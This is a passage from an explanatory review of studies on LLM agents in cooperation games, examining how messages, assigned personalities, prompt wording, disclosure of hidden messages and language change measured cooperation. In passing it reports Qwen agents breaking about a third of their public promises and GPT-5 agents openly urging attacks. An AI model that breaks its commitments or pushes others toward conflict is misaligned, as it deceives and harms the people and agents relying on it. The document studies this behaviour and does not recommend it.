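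A different choice of model would have changed the study's conclusion. In a January 2026 version, Buscemi and colleagues reported results only for GPT-4o because Claude and Mistral played unstably. English was the most cooperative condition for GPT-4o in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, but the least cooperative in both games for selfish DeepSeek agents. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with the same software, found that messages made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma but made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in most of the English-language games.

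### How assigned personalities complicate the results

The personalities come from the software, *FAIRGAME*. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) chose "cooperative" and "selfish" because game theorists commonly use these traits to describe behaviour. Personality labels can strongly affect play even without messages. In one of their tests, an agent cast as Adolf Hitler consistently defected and one cast as Mahatma Gandhi consistently cooperated.

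In the one-shot games of the 2026 study, Mistral followed its label with few exceptions. Cooperative pairs cooperated almost 100% of the time, mixed pairs about 50% and selfish pairs almost never. Selfish agents defected even in Harmony, where defecting lowers an agent's own payoff whatever the other player does and the prompt includes an explicit statement that cooperating is always better. Mistral therefore seems to have treated "selfish" as an instruction to pick the uncooperative option, rather than as a reason to maximise its own payoff. If a label has already pushed cooperation to 0%, messages can only raise it, and if the label has pushed it to 100%, they can only lower it. Messages may have little influence at all when the model treats the label as an order.

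The effect of a label also varies with details that shouldn't matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used the same one-line personalities in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without messages. They multiplied all the penalties by a constant, which in theory leaves the game unchanged. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated more as "selfish" agents than as "cooperative" ones. At larger scales, the Claude and Gemini models cooperated more as "cooperative" agents. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the layout of a personality description. This shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point.

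Personalities are a confound in the message experiment because some message prompts reinforce them. The prompts for English messages and instructed numbers include an instruction to stay in character. The prompt for purposeless numbers doesn't, and agents in the other two conditions get no message prompt. Comparing English with silence may therefore partly measure how much the reminder strengthens the personality label.

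The reminder can't explain the largest differences, though. Selfish Haiku pairs cooperated 2% of the time with English messages and 53% with instructed decimal numbers, though both conditions included the reminder. DeepSeek's selfish pairs remained cooperative with instructed numbers despite the reminder, and GPT-4o's selfish pairs became more cooperative with English, although a stronger selfish label should make them less so. The remaining possible explanations are the words themselves and the instructions to be convincing and treat the scenario as real. An English condition without those instructions would separate the two effects.

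In mixed pairs, personality is also tied to the order of writing. Agent 1 always wrote first, and agent 2 saw that message before writing its own. In the printed examples, the cooperative agent writes first and the selfish one replies. The roles never swapped, so the study didn't test what happens when the selfish agent writes first. It also didn't include agents without a personality, although the software allows them. Its results therefore provide little evidence about how messages affect models with no assigned personality, which many other cheap-talk experiments use.

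### Whether moves depend on the messages received

Averages can hide strong responses to messages, as they did in Granite's replays. Buscemi and colleagues therefore also tested whether an agent's move depended on which numbers it had received. They reduced each message to its most frequent number, grouped the less common ones together, and calculated the mutual information between this feature F and the receiver's action A:

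I(F; A) = Σ p(f, a) log₂ [p(f, a) / (p(f) p(a))]

The sum runs over every combination of feature and action. The result is 0 if knowing the message feature doesn't help predict the action. Suppose half the messages consist mostly of 3s and half mostly of 5s. If receivers cooperate 80% of the time after 3s and 20% after 5s, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If they always cooperate after 3s and never after 5s, it is 1 bit.

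Small samples produce some mutual information by chance. To allow for this, the program shuffled the messages among the games 300 times and checked whether the real value was unusually high. It ran a separate test for each combination of model, game, pair type and number format, excluding combinations that had fewer than 60 observations or in which every move was the same.

| Source of the numbers, one-shot games | Combinations with significant dependence |
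|---|---|
| Injected | 0 of 53 |
| Instructed | 21 of 60 |
| Purposeless | 23 of 57 |

Chance alone should produce about three significant results in each row. Giving the numbers a communicative purpose seems to have made no difference, since numbers without one did as well.

The zero for injected numbers overstates the contrast. A random sequence of ten numbers rarely repeats any of them, so its "most frequent number" is close to arbitrary, and almost all injected messages end up in the same leftover group. Buscemi and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the test with messages sorted into four equal groups by average value. The gap was then smaller but still clear, with dependence in 3 of 53 combinations for injected numbers and 28 of 117 for numbers that agents had written.

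Buscemi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to numbers written by other agents. They reason that in a one-shot game with fixed personalities, the received message is the only input that varies between games. But the agent's own message also varies, and it is in the prompt when the agent chooses its move. Suppose writing a string of 1s makes agent 1 more likely to cooperate, and agent 2 copies the 1s in its reply. Across many games, agent 1 will then tend to cooperate after receiving 1s, even if it ignores every reply. Agents did build on each other's sequences. In one game, agent 2 continued the Fibonacci series that agent 1 had started.

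Mixed pairs raise a more serious problem because the test pools both players' data. In the typical Snowdrift exchange, the cooperative agent receives 5s and the selfish agent receives 3s. If both follow their labels, 5s will precede cooperation and 3s will precede defection, so the test will show strong dependence even though neither agent responded to the messages. Shuffling messages only among agents in the same role would prevent this, but no such restriction appears in the published procedure. Up to 32 of the 96 possible combinations for each source of numbers are mixed pairs, and the published totals don't show how many of the significant results came from them.

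Injected numbers can't reveal either source of false results, because the generator's output is unrelated to the agents' personalities and to anything they write. The low count for injected numbers shows that the statistical test rarely finds dependence in pure noise, but not that the dependence found elsewhere comes from reading the partner's message. Testing only agent 2 would be more convincing, because agent 1 wrote first and agent 2 couldn't have influenced that message.

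The test also can't show that injected numbers have no effect. It compares one random sequence with another, so it would show no difference if every sequence affected an agent equally. Mistral's cooperation fell sharply when numbers were injected, regardless of which numbers they were.

Lowe and colleagues distinguish "positive signaling", in which an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from "positive listening", in which messages change the receiver's behaviour. They trained pairs of small neural networks on games with random payoffs and found signaling without listening. The networks' messages predicted their own next actions about as well when the program replaced every message with a random one before delivery (0.198 on their measure) as when it delivered the messages unchanged (0.202). Messages and actions were related because the same internal layers produced both.

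A language model also produces its message and its move from much the same prompt, so a match between them is weak evidence that either agent used the message. The instructed numbers didn't reliably predict the sender's move. In 18 of 50 mixed Stag Hunt games, the cooperative GPT-4o agent sent ten 4s and got ten 3s back. After that exchange, it hunted stag in nine games and hare in the other nine.

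Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring listening with a method much like replay, in which only the message changes. In 89% of their games with two actions per player, the change had almost no effect on the receiver's action probabilities. In the number experiment, this method would keep an agent's personality and its own message fixed and swap only the numbers from its partner.

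## Changing what agents are told about the channel

Researchers can also keep the real messages and change what agents are told about the channel. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou hid some messages from each agent, and told the agents about this in some matches but not in others. Groups that knew about the hiding almost never cooperated fully, while groups that didn't know usually did.

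### Hidden words in the Stag Hunt

The agents played the four-player Stag Hunt that pays each player 10 for hunting stag together and 3 for hunting hare. Each group had one agent from each of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind the best models of late 2026. A match lasted five rounds, and each condition had 20 matches.

Each agent sent one word per round. In the broadcast arrangement, every agent saw every word. In the ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In the star, the hub agent saw every word, and the other three saw only the hub's word. The table gives the group cooperation rate with its 95% margin, followed by the share of individual moves that were stag.

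| Arrangement | Disclosed to agents | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 70% ± 15 (individual 82%) | 100% ± 0 (100%) |
| Ring | 5% ± 5 (35%) | 100% ± 0 (100%) |
| Star | 0% ± 0 (24%) | 80% ± 13 (88%) |

The group rate hides how much the models differed in the disclosed ring. Llama still hunted stag in 67% of its moves there and Qwen in 59%, but Mixtral did so in only 7% and DeepSeek in 8%. Every group included one agent of each model, so the group rate could not exceed Mixtral's 7%, whatever Llama and Qwen did. Mixtral and DeepSeek account for about 70% of the difference in individual cooperation between the two rings.

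In the undisclosed ring, each agent saw one word fewer than in the broadcast arrangement, but everyone still hunted stag in every round, so the missing word did no measurable harm by itself. The undisclosed ring also gave 96% to 100% cooperation in two other line-ups, both with GPT-4o and one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well. In the undisclosed star, three of the four agents saw only one other player's word, and the group rate was 20 points lower than in the ring, so losing more messages may have had some effect.

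### Other differences between the two rings

The appendix prints the changes to the prompts, and disclosure is only one of them.

| Part of the prompt | Disclosed ring | Undisclosed ring |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | "You can only see messages from your neighbors"; other messages "are hidden" | Not mentioned |
| Added to the reasoning request | "Consider what unseen players might have said. Is it safe to cooperate?" | Nothing |
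| Number of players | Four | "a group of players" or "a multiplayer game" |
| Past rounds | Apparently everyone's words and moves | Only those of visible players |

The question about safety could lower cooperation even if no messages were hidden, just as the instruction to analyse "the risk of coordination failure" may have done in the no-message prompt of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. Stag is never safe in this game, because a single player who hunts hare leaves everyone who hunts stag with nothing.

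Hiding past moves can't explain why everyone in the undisclosed ring hunted stag in every round, since there were no defections to hide. It could still have affected the undisclosed star, where some agents hunted hare. It may also have widened the gap between the two rings, because agents in the disclosed ring could apparently see and react to every earlier defection. Comparing first-round moves would avoid this problem, but El Mir and colleagues give round-by-round rates only for their baseline and for games with scripted defectors.

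Other experiments don't show a consistent effect of seeing past moves. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested groups of ten agents that ran on a small Qwen model and could not exchange messages. They varied how many of the others each agent could observe. In a public goods game, groups did worse when every agent could observe all the others than when agents saw only an anonymous summary. In a Stag Hunt that required unanimity, the agents coordinated on stag under nearly every arrangement, so there was little room for an effect.

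Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, found the opposite in a public goods game with larger models. Contributions fell by an estimated 3 percentage points per round, and showing agents each player's contribution, rather than the group average, offset that decline. The two studies differ in models, rules and what the less informed agents saw, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

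### When every message was visible

Three conditions in the Stag Hunt study hid nothing. They provide a cleaner test of the wording than the two rings do.

| Condition | Number of players in the prompt | Statement that all words are visible | Group cooperation rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Given | No | 77% (64 to 90) |
| Disclosed broadcast | Given | Yes | 70% (55 to 85) |
| Undisclosed broadcast | Removed | No | 100% (100 to 100) |

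The first two rates are well below the 96.7% that the earlier study reported for this game. Telling agents that they could see every word had no clear effect. The rate fell by 7 points, but with these margins the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. It is also unclear whether the disclosed broadcast prompt included the question about safety. The appendix describes the question as an addition to the disclosed conditions in general, but its request to consider "unseen players" makes no sense in the broadcast condition, where there are none.

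Judging by the printed prompts, the baseline and the undisclosed broadcast differ only in whether they give the number of players. Agents who weren't told the number could still count the four words in front of them when they chose a move, yet group cooperation was 23 points higher when the prompt left the number out. If that difference is real, it comes from the wording and not from anything the agents learned about the game or about each other.

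The interval for the undisclosed broadcast is too narrow. El Mir and colleagues calculated it by resampling the observed results, and resampling 20 identical matches produces no variation. Even with no failures in 20 matches, the long-run share of matches with a failure could be as high as about 14%. Still, chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference of 23 points.

The wording seems to have had little influence on how these groups started, since 98% of first-round moves in the baseline were already stag. The baseline rate then fell to 85% by the fifth round, so most of the gap opened once agents had past moves to react to. Perhaps the number of players made agents react more cautiously to those moves. Or a few defections, which may have had little to do with the wording, may have led to others.

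GPT-4o's first moves suggest a more direct effect. Under the ordinary prompt, which gives the number of players, GPT-4o hunted hare in the first round of 8 out of 13 matches in one line-up and 4 out of 14 in another. These matches included a scripted defector, but it had broadcast "stag" like a cooperator and had not yet made a visible move. In the undisclosed ring, the same line-ups cooperated at least 96% of the time, so GPT-4o must have hunted stag in most rounds. The displayed words also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating the number of players.

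Cooperation differed by 30 points between disclosed and undisclosed groups even when there was nothing to disclose, so agents' knowledge of hidden messages can't explain all of the 95-point gap between the two rings. A better comparison is between the disclosed broadcast and the disclosed ring, because both prompts give the number of players. Cooperation was still 65 points lower in the ring, and the undisclosed ring suggests that the missing word didn't cause this drop.

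### Reasoning about hidden information

El Mir and colleagues attribute the collapse to "meta-reasoning", in which an agent that knows some words are hidden starts to think about players whose intentions it can't see, becomes uncertain and chooses hare. They present this explanation as established in their abstract but as a conjecture in their discussion of the results.

One missing word should not make much difference to an agent that trusts its neighbours. Suppose it thinks each neighbour is 90% likely to hunt stag. Stag is then the better choice as long as the player opposite is more than 37% likely to do so, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.37 is about 0.3, the threshold in this game. To justify hare, the agent has to doubt its neighbours as well. It might do so if it realises that they may also be worried about someone they can't see.

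People respond to this kind of uncertainty. In experiments reported in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), participants decided whether to attempt a risky joint venture. Some learned the payoffs privately, some also knew that their partner had learned them, and some heard them over a loudspeaker with their partner, so each knew that the other knew. About 10% tried to coordinate with private knowledge, just under half with shared knowledge and about 90% with common knowledge, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

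In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) had groups of people play a coordination game and leave advice for the group that replaced them. The new players were most likely to coordinate when the advice was public and everyone knew that everyone had received it.

The undisclosed ring fits this pattern if agents wrongly assumed that everyone saw the same words and this mistake helped them coordinate. The disclosed ring removed that assumption. However, the human experiments changed only what people knew, whereas the disclosed ring also added a pointed question about safety. A model could answer "no" and hunt hare without reasoning about what its neighbours know. Running the disclosed ring without the question would show how much the question contributed.

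A similar problem affects *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), a study of agents trying to agree on a number. The agents had no preference over which number the group chose. In runs with no malicious agents, groups running on Qwen3-14B reached a valid agreement 59.1% of the time when the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, and 75.4% of the time with the alternative prompt. This suggests that a remark about the other agents can disrupt cooperation even when no one has anything to gain from betrayal. But the alternative prompt also stated that every agent was honest and added "trust them!", so the difference combines the harm from a warning with the benefit of reassurance.

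Both studies are evidence against a simple version of the social-context explanation, in which any reminder of other players encourages cooperation. The prompts in the disclosed ring mentioned the other players more than those in the undisclosed ring did, yet the agents cooperated far less. Cooperation seems to depend more on what a prompt implies about the other players than on how often it mentions them.

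### Public and private messages

An experimenter can also vary who receives a message. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) did this in a public goods game before adding managers and elections. Five agents running on the same model played 20 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and every token it contributed returned 0.32 tokens to each member of the group. Agents could send no messages, one public message per round, one private message to a single agent, or both.

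Seyedin and colleagues counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gave one token out of 20 counted the same as one that gave all 20. The table therefore shows both the cooperation rate and the average contribution. The six models include Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026.

| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
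|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0%, 0 tokens | 15.5%, 1.2 | 55.5%, 5.3 | 62%, 5.7 |
| Grok | 4.5%, 0.4 | 77.5%, 12.2 | 95%, 19.0 | 95%, 19.0 |
| Gemini | 55.5%, 5.6 | 31.5%, 3.3 | 99.5%, 15.0 | 93%, 18.5 |
| DeepSeek | 97%, 9.7 | 98%, 13.5 | 100%, 15.1 | 100%, 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5%, 9.95 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 12.4 | 100%, 10.0 |
| Claude | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 16.6 | 100%, 20.0 | 100%, 19.9 |
| Average | 59%, 5.9 | 70%, 9.5 | 92%, 14.5 | 92%, 14.7 |

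Public messages raised both averages much more than private ones, and adding a private channel to a public one brought almost no further gain. The cooperation rate does not capture some large changes. For example, Claude's rate was 100% throughout, but its contributions doubled with public messages. Private messages clearly raised token contributions for Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, made little difference for GPT-4o and Qwen, and lowered contributions only for Gemini.

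Only Gemini's result thus supports the conclusion that a private channel can be worse than silence, and that result is fragile. In a separate baseline experiment with nominally the same settings, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time without messages, compared with 55.5% here. That 40-point gap is larger than the 24-point fall with private messages. DeepSeek's cooperation rate without messages also differed, at 64% in the baseline experiment and 97% here.

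The rates may have been so unstable because there were few matches. Seyedin and colleagues report five matches per setup in one place and two to five in another. Five matches would contain 500 moves, which can't produce a rate of 55.5%. All the rates in the table are multiples of half a percentage point, which fits two matches of 100 moves each. Gemini's 55.5% could then come from one group that cooperated almost throughout and another that hardly cooperated at all. Grok's increases are more convincing because they are larger, but the study reports no margins of error.

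### Why public messages might work better

Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages lead to side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public messages create norms. Side deals are a doubtful explanation for Gemini's fall, because only Claude and Qwen offered private deals in their later experiments with an elected but unpaid manager. In the games without a manager, nobody could enforce public promises either. Qwen broke about a third of the promises it made when it had only a public channel.

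The two channels also differ in how much agents read. A public message reaches four others, so each agent can receive four messages per round. If everyone sends one private message, each agent receives one on average. Public messages may work better because everyone knows that the whole group has seen them, as in the human experiments on common knowledge, or because each agent receives more of them. Sending the same text privately to all four other players would separate these explanations.

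Grok's messages may have caused little of the rise in its cooperation. Its cooperation rate rose from 4.5% to 77.5% when it had only a private channel, but across all the experiments it sent about one private message for every 100 opportunities. It may have written more when it had no public channel, but if it didn't, two matches would contain about two private messages, and most of the rise would have to come from the prompt that offered the channel.

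The wording of the prompts makes this plausible. When agents have both channels, the prompt explains how they may send messages before deciding. When they have neither, it says they can't communicate and adds, "Decide your contribution based on the game state only." That sentence could discourage a model from considering fairness or what the group might expect, so the silent condition may understate how much the models cooperate when the prompt doesn't mention communication. The appendix doesn't include the wording for the public-only and private-only conditions.

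The printed response format also puts private reasoning, messages and a contribution in a single reply. If the program used that format here, an agent had to choose its contribution before it could read any message from the same round. First-round contributions would then show the combined effect of the prompt and of writing a message, but not the effect of other agents' messages. Those messages could affect only later rounds, when agents would also be reacting to earlier contributions.

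Seyedin and colleagues tested one kind of social cue by telling agents that the other players were AI systems, humans, a mixture of both, or of unknown type. For five of the six models, cooperation stayed between 96% and 100% whatever the agents were told. But these groups had full communication and an elected manager who could punish them, which left almost no room for a cue to increase cooperation.

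### Whether any channel raises cooperation

Talk can produce large gains when agents have to work out compatible plans. In the negotiation task of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents claimed parts of a limited supply, and several turns of free conversation improved results for every model. Under competitive conditions, joint efficiency rose from 18.0% to 63.2%, and the share of rounds in which the pair stayed within the supply rose from 21.8% to 69.5%. The content of the messages has an obvious use in this task, because an agent benefits from learning what its partner plans to take. However, the study compares talk only with silence, so it does not show whether the content caused the gains.

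The disclosed ring and star are the strongest evidence against expecting every channel to raise cooperation. Agents exchanged real messages in a game where one-word messages had reportedly brought near-perfect cooperation, yet cooperation reached only 5% in the ring and 0% in the star. El Mir and colleagues ran no silent condition, so these restricted channels may still have helped individual agents a little. But almost none of the reported group-level benefit remained once the prompt drew attention to what agents couldn't see.

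## How prompt wording, language and model choice alter the measured effect

A change of wording can move a language model's cooperation rate by tens of points, but that alone doesn't undermine a comparison between messages and silence. If both conditions use the new wording and both rates rise equally, the difference between them stays the same. The measured effect changes only when the wording affects one condition more than the other. Any two rows of this invented example form a two-by-two comparison:

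| Wording | No messages | Messages | Effect of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Second | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| Third | 85% | 90% | +5 points |

The second wording raises cooperation by 20 points both with and without messages, so the effect of messages stays at 30 points. The third raises cooperation mainly among agents without messages, which reduces the effect to 5 points and makes messages seem to add little. Statisticians call the difference between two effects an interaction, here 5 − 30 = −25 points. A study that used the first wording without messages and the second with them would report an effect of 50 points, 20 of which would come from the wording.

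### One comparison under three wordings

Lorè and Heydari looked for such interactions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They used the same four small models and six framings as Lorè and colleagues used in their 19,200 matches. They ran every comparison with a standard prompt, a version with a few words changed, and a heavily reworded version with the same content. For each combination of model, framing and wording, they ran 100 ten-round matches with messages and 100 without.

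They measured how steady cooperation was. They averaged cooperation across all agents in each round, fitted a smooth curve to the ten averages and calculated the typical distance between the averages and the curve. A distance of 0 means cooperation followed a smooth path, and one near 0.5 means it swung back and forth. Like expected switching, this measure ignores which move agents settle on, so the test can't show whether cooperation still rises when the prompt is reworded.

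Messages made play significantly steadier in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and framing with the standard prompt, 15 with the lightly changed one and 12 with the heavily reworded one. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in each set, so the general finding holds up well. The size of the effect is less stable, as Qwen's results in the business framing show:

| Wording | Distance without messages | Distance with messages | Reduction |
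|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.408 | 0.005 | 0.404 |
| A few words changed | 0.296 | 0.042 | 0.254 |
| Heavily reworded | 0.126 | 0.003 | 0.123 |

Nearly all the variation is in the condition without messages. Heavy rewording alone removed most of the instability. That left less for messages to remove, and their apparent benefit fell by 70%. The 95% intervals for the first and last reductions are far apart, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

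Other apparent interactions are weaker. With the standard prompt, messages made Falcon's behavior significantly steadier in three framings, but with a heavily reworded prompt they did so only in a fourth, the neutral one. This difference doesn't show that the wording mattered, because a very small change can move a result across the threshold of significance. In the neutral framing, the estimated reduction in variability was 0.019 with the standard prompt (95% interval −0.014 to 0.062) and 0.042 with the reworded one (0.010 to 0.075), and the intervals mostly overlap.

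In the framing about colleagues, messages made Gemma's play significantly less steady when the prompt was heavily reworded, but had no clear effect with the standard prompt. The intervals for the two prompts overlap slightly, so the evidence for a reversal is only suggestive, although the few reversals Lorè et al. found were also in framings about friends or colleagues.

### Choosing the likeliest move every time

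Lorè and Heydari also repeated the comparison at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likelier move. The 100 matches in a condition are then nearly identical, so they provide little more information than one match.

Without messages, Qwen and Granite produced the same distance, 0.5236, in 11 of their 12 combinations, as would be expected if all the agents alternated between the two moves in unison. The alternation that inflated these models' gains in the 19,200-match study therefore doesn't seem to depend on random sampling. Messages reduced the distance to 0.1 or less in all 11 combinations.

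Falcon and Gemma were perfectly steady without messages. Messages changed nothing in five of the six framings, but in the framing about friends they raised Falcon's distance from 0 to 0.43. At the usual temperature of 0.8, messages had no clear effect on Falcon in that framing.

Temperature 0 can exaggerate a message's small effects and hide its large ones. If a message lowers the probability of cooperation from 51% to 49%, the cooperation rate hardly changes when actions are sampled, but at temperature 0 the model switches from always cooperating to always defecting. If a message lowers the probability from 95% to 55%, the model still always cooperates at temperature 0, and the message seems to have no effect.

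### Other languages

Translation changes both the wording of the whole prompt and the language in which agents write to each other. In their 2025 experiment, Buscemi and colleagues ran the Prisoner's Dilemma in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with native speakers checking the translations. They used GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, both well behind the best models of late 2026, and ran each configuration ten times.

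With messages, Llama's total penalties fell in Arabic and in most of the English games but rose in Vietnamese. Llama already had its lowest penalties in Vietnamese, which left less room for improvement but can't explain the increase. GPT-4o's penalties rose slightly in all three languages. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication fosters cooperation in this game, but only Llama's results in Arabic and English support that.

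Total penalties are also an imperfect measure of cooperation. In the harsh version of the game, two cooperators receive a penalty of 5 each, while a lone cooperator receives 10 and the defector nothing. The total is 10 in both cases, so it does not change if only one player in each pair defects and cooperation falls from 100% to 50%.

The pattern across languages reversed in a second game, the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. If they match, the player who prefers that choice gets 10 and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. Llama did as well or better with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse in English and Arabic. The estimates are very uncertain, but they show no language in which messages generally help.

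The assigned personalities mattered more in some languages than in others. In English and Vietnamese, pairs with a selfish agent tended to have higher penalties, especially when the agents could exchange messages, but in Arabic the penalties varied little.

### Telling agents how long the game will last

Buscemi and colleagues told agents the number of rounds in some games and not in others. In English, telling them made Llama's messages slightly longer (651 to 683 characters per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma) and GPT-4o's slightly shorter (521 to 496).

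*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* provides a clearer test of how knowing a game's length affects agents' moves. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking alone, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. Every game had a limit of ten periods. The share of games ending in an attack rose from 65% when agents did not know the limit to 100% when they did. Claude Sonnet went from no attacks to an attack in every game.

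Telling agents how long the game lasts changes their incentives as well as the wording of the prompt. In the last period, an agent has no future cooperation to protect and gains by attacking. If both agents expect this, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A study that announces the length in only one condition therefore compares two different games. No condition in the experiment combined a known length with messages, so the results don't show whether messages could have prevented the collapse.

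### A fall in conflict before any message arrived

The communication condition of the same study kept the game length unknown and reduced the share of games with an attack from 65% to 42.5%. Agents wrote a message in both conditions, but the program showed it to the other agent only in the communication condition, so writing a message can't by itself explain the difference.

Reading messages can't explain the fall either, because almost every attack came in the first period, before agents could see any messages. The program added messages to a public log that agents saw only from the next period on. There were 51 first-period attacks in 80 games without the channel and 33 in 80 games with it. That difference of 18 games accounts for the entire 22.5-point fall.

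The cause must therefore be something about having a channel, such as the prompt's description of it or the prospect of talking later. An agent that expects to talk later has a sensible reason to wait, since an attack ends the game and any chance of an agreement. An agent may also cooperate more when it knows that the other will read its message. The study's explanation is that messages let agents build trust and shared rules. This could apply to later periods, but by then there were almost no attacks left to prevent.

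### Rewording that matters and rewording that doesn't

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much wording affects cooperation. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a vote between options A and B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others also choose B. The first prompt opens with the guarantee that A voters survive and then states the danger of B. The second says that B voters die if most people choose A and that everyone survives if most people choose B.

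Models chose B in 4.3% of answers with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second. The share rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek models. Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, and they nearly are, but the second leaves models to infer that A is always safe. B is also not clearly the cooperative option, because everyone survives if everyone chooses A too. The result shows that models respond strongly to which outcomes a prompt spells out, which is a broader matter than whether its tone is friendly.

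*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) found almost no effect of rewording. The study tested 41 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters in six group games. One prompt had terse instructions and a heading for the rules, while the other reworded the rules and presented the game as a group activity in flowing prose. On a scale from 0 for the best group outcome to 1 for the selfish equilibrium, the two prompts differed by an average of 0.007, with an interval that just reached zero.

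The single coefficient is an average, so it could be close to zero even if the prose version made half the models more cooperative and the other half less so. The contrast with the voting study is still informative, because both of Kumar and colleagues' prompts gave the payoffs and described much the same consequences. Such rewording seems to have little effect on average, whereas changing the stated facts or the outcomes that a prompt emphasises can have a large one. However, Ye and colleagues found with GPT-5.2 that even a purely visual change can matter.

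Results also depend on what a prompt leads a model to think about. Kumar and colleagues found no effect from asking models to reason step by step, but "theory-of-mind" prompting, which directs a model to consider the other players' thinking, moved play 0.035 closer to the best group outcome. This small but clear effect fits the idea that a communication phase could help by drawing attention to the other players rather than by adding reasoning in general.

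Neither study compared messages with silence under both wordings, so neither measured whether wording changes the effect of messages. Wang and Zhang suggest that framing has more influence on isolated agents because they have only the prompt to guide them. If so, wording would change cooperation more without messages than with them, as it did for Qwen in the business framing. But Wang and Zhang tested only isolated agents.

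### Floors and ceilings

Even with identical wording, the measured effect depends on how often a model cooperates without messages. A model that never does can gain up to 100 percentage points, while one that always does can't gain anything (floor and ceiling effects). The attack game includes both extremes, with 20 games per model in each condition. The rates below are derived from its reported averages and differences.

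| Model | Games without an attack, no messages | Games without an attack, messages | Gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5% | 10% | 5 | 95 |
| Gemini | 10% | 50% | 40 | 90 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 25% | 70% | 45 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The average gain of 22.5 points is not typical of any of these models. Sonnet gained nothing because it made no attacks even without messages, so its result doesn't show whether it responds to them. GPT-5 had the most room to improve but barely did, and nearly half of its public messages argued openly for attacking.

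Measuring the effect in percentage points can also make equal influences look unequal. If a message multiplies the odds of cooperation, p/(1 − p), by four, a model that starts at 50% rises to 80%, a gain of 30 points. A model that starts at 5% rises to 17%, a gain of 12 points, and one that starts at 90% rises to 97%, a gain of 7 points. Some apparent differences between models or wordings could therefore come from their baselines alone.

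When a model rarely cooperates without messages, confusion alone can raise its cooperation rate. If a meaningless message leads a model that always defects to choose randomly between cooperating and defecting half the time, its cooperation rate rises from 0% to 25%. The same message would lower the rate of a model that always cooperates from 100% to 75%. A rise from zero is therefore weak evidence that agents understood or trusted what they read.

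A ceiling may also come from the measure rather than the model. In the public goods game of Seyedin and colleagues, Claude's contributions doubled, but its cooperation rate did not reflect the increase. Gemini's baseline in that study was unstable. Public messages raised its cooperation rate by 44 points compared with one no-message result, but by only 3.5 compared with the other.

### Where recent models start

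In one-shot dilemmas, recent models often have a baseline cooperation rate near zero. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed each model to maximise its own points in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and two other dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with reasoning on or off) and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model defected almost every time. The much older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

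In Li and Shirado's public goods game, which had no such instruction, GPT-4o's cooperation started near the maximum. The payoffs and the number of players also differed, and Tewolde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason first, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the instruction. Still, the same model's cooperation can start near the minimum or the maximum, depending on the set-up.

When the models in *CoopEval* played the same partner repeatedly, average payoffs rose from 7% to 59% of the way between universal defection and universal cooperation. From this higher baseline, messages could either raise or lower cooperation. The Stag Hunt also leaves room for improvement, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on stag.

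Baseline cooperation can vary widely among models released in 2026. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies from several models. When two neutral strategies met, cooperation was 100% for Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. When two aggressive strategies met, it was 0% for Claude, 1% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 41% for Gemini.

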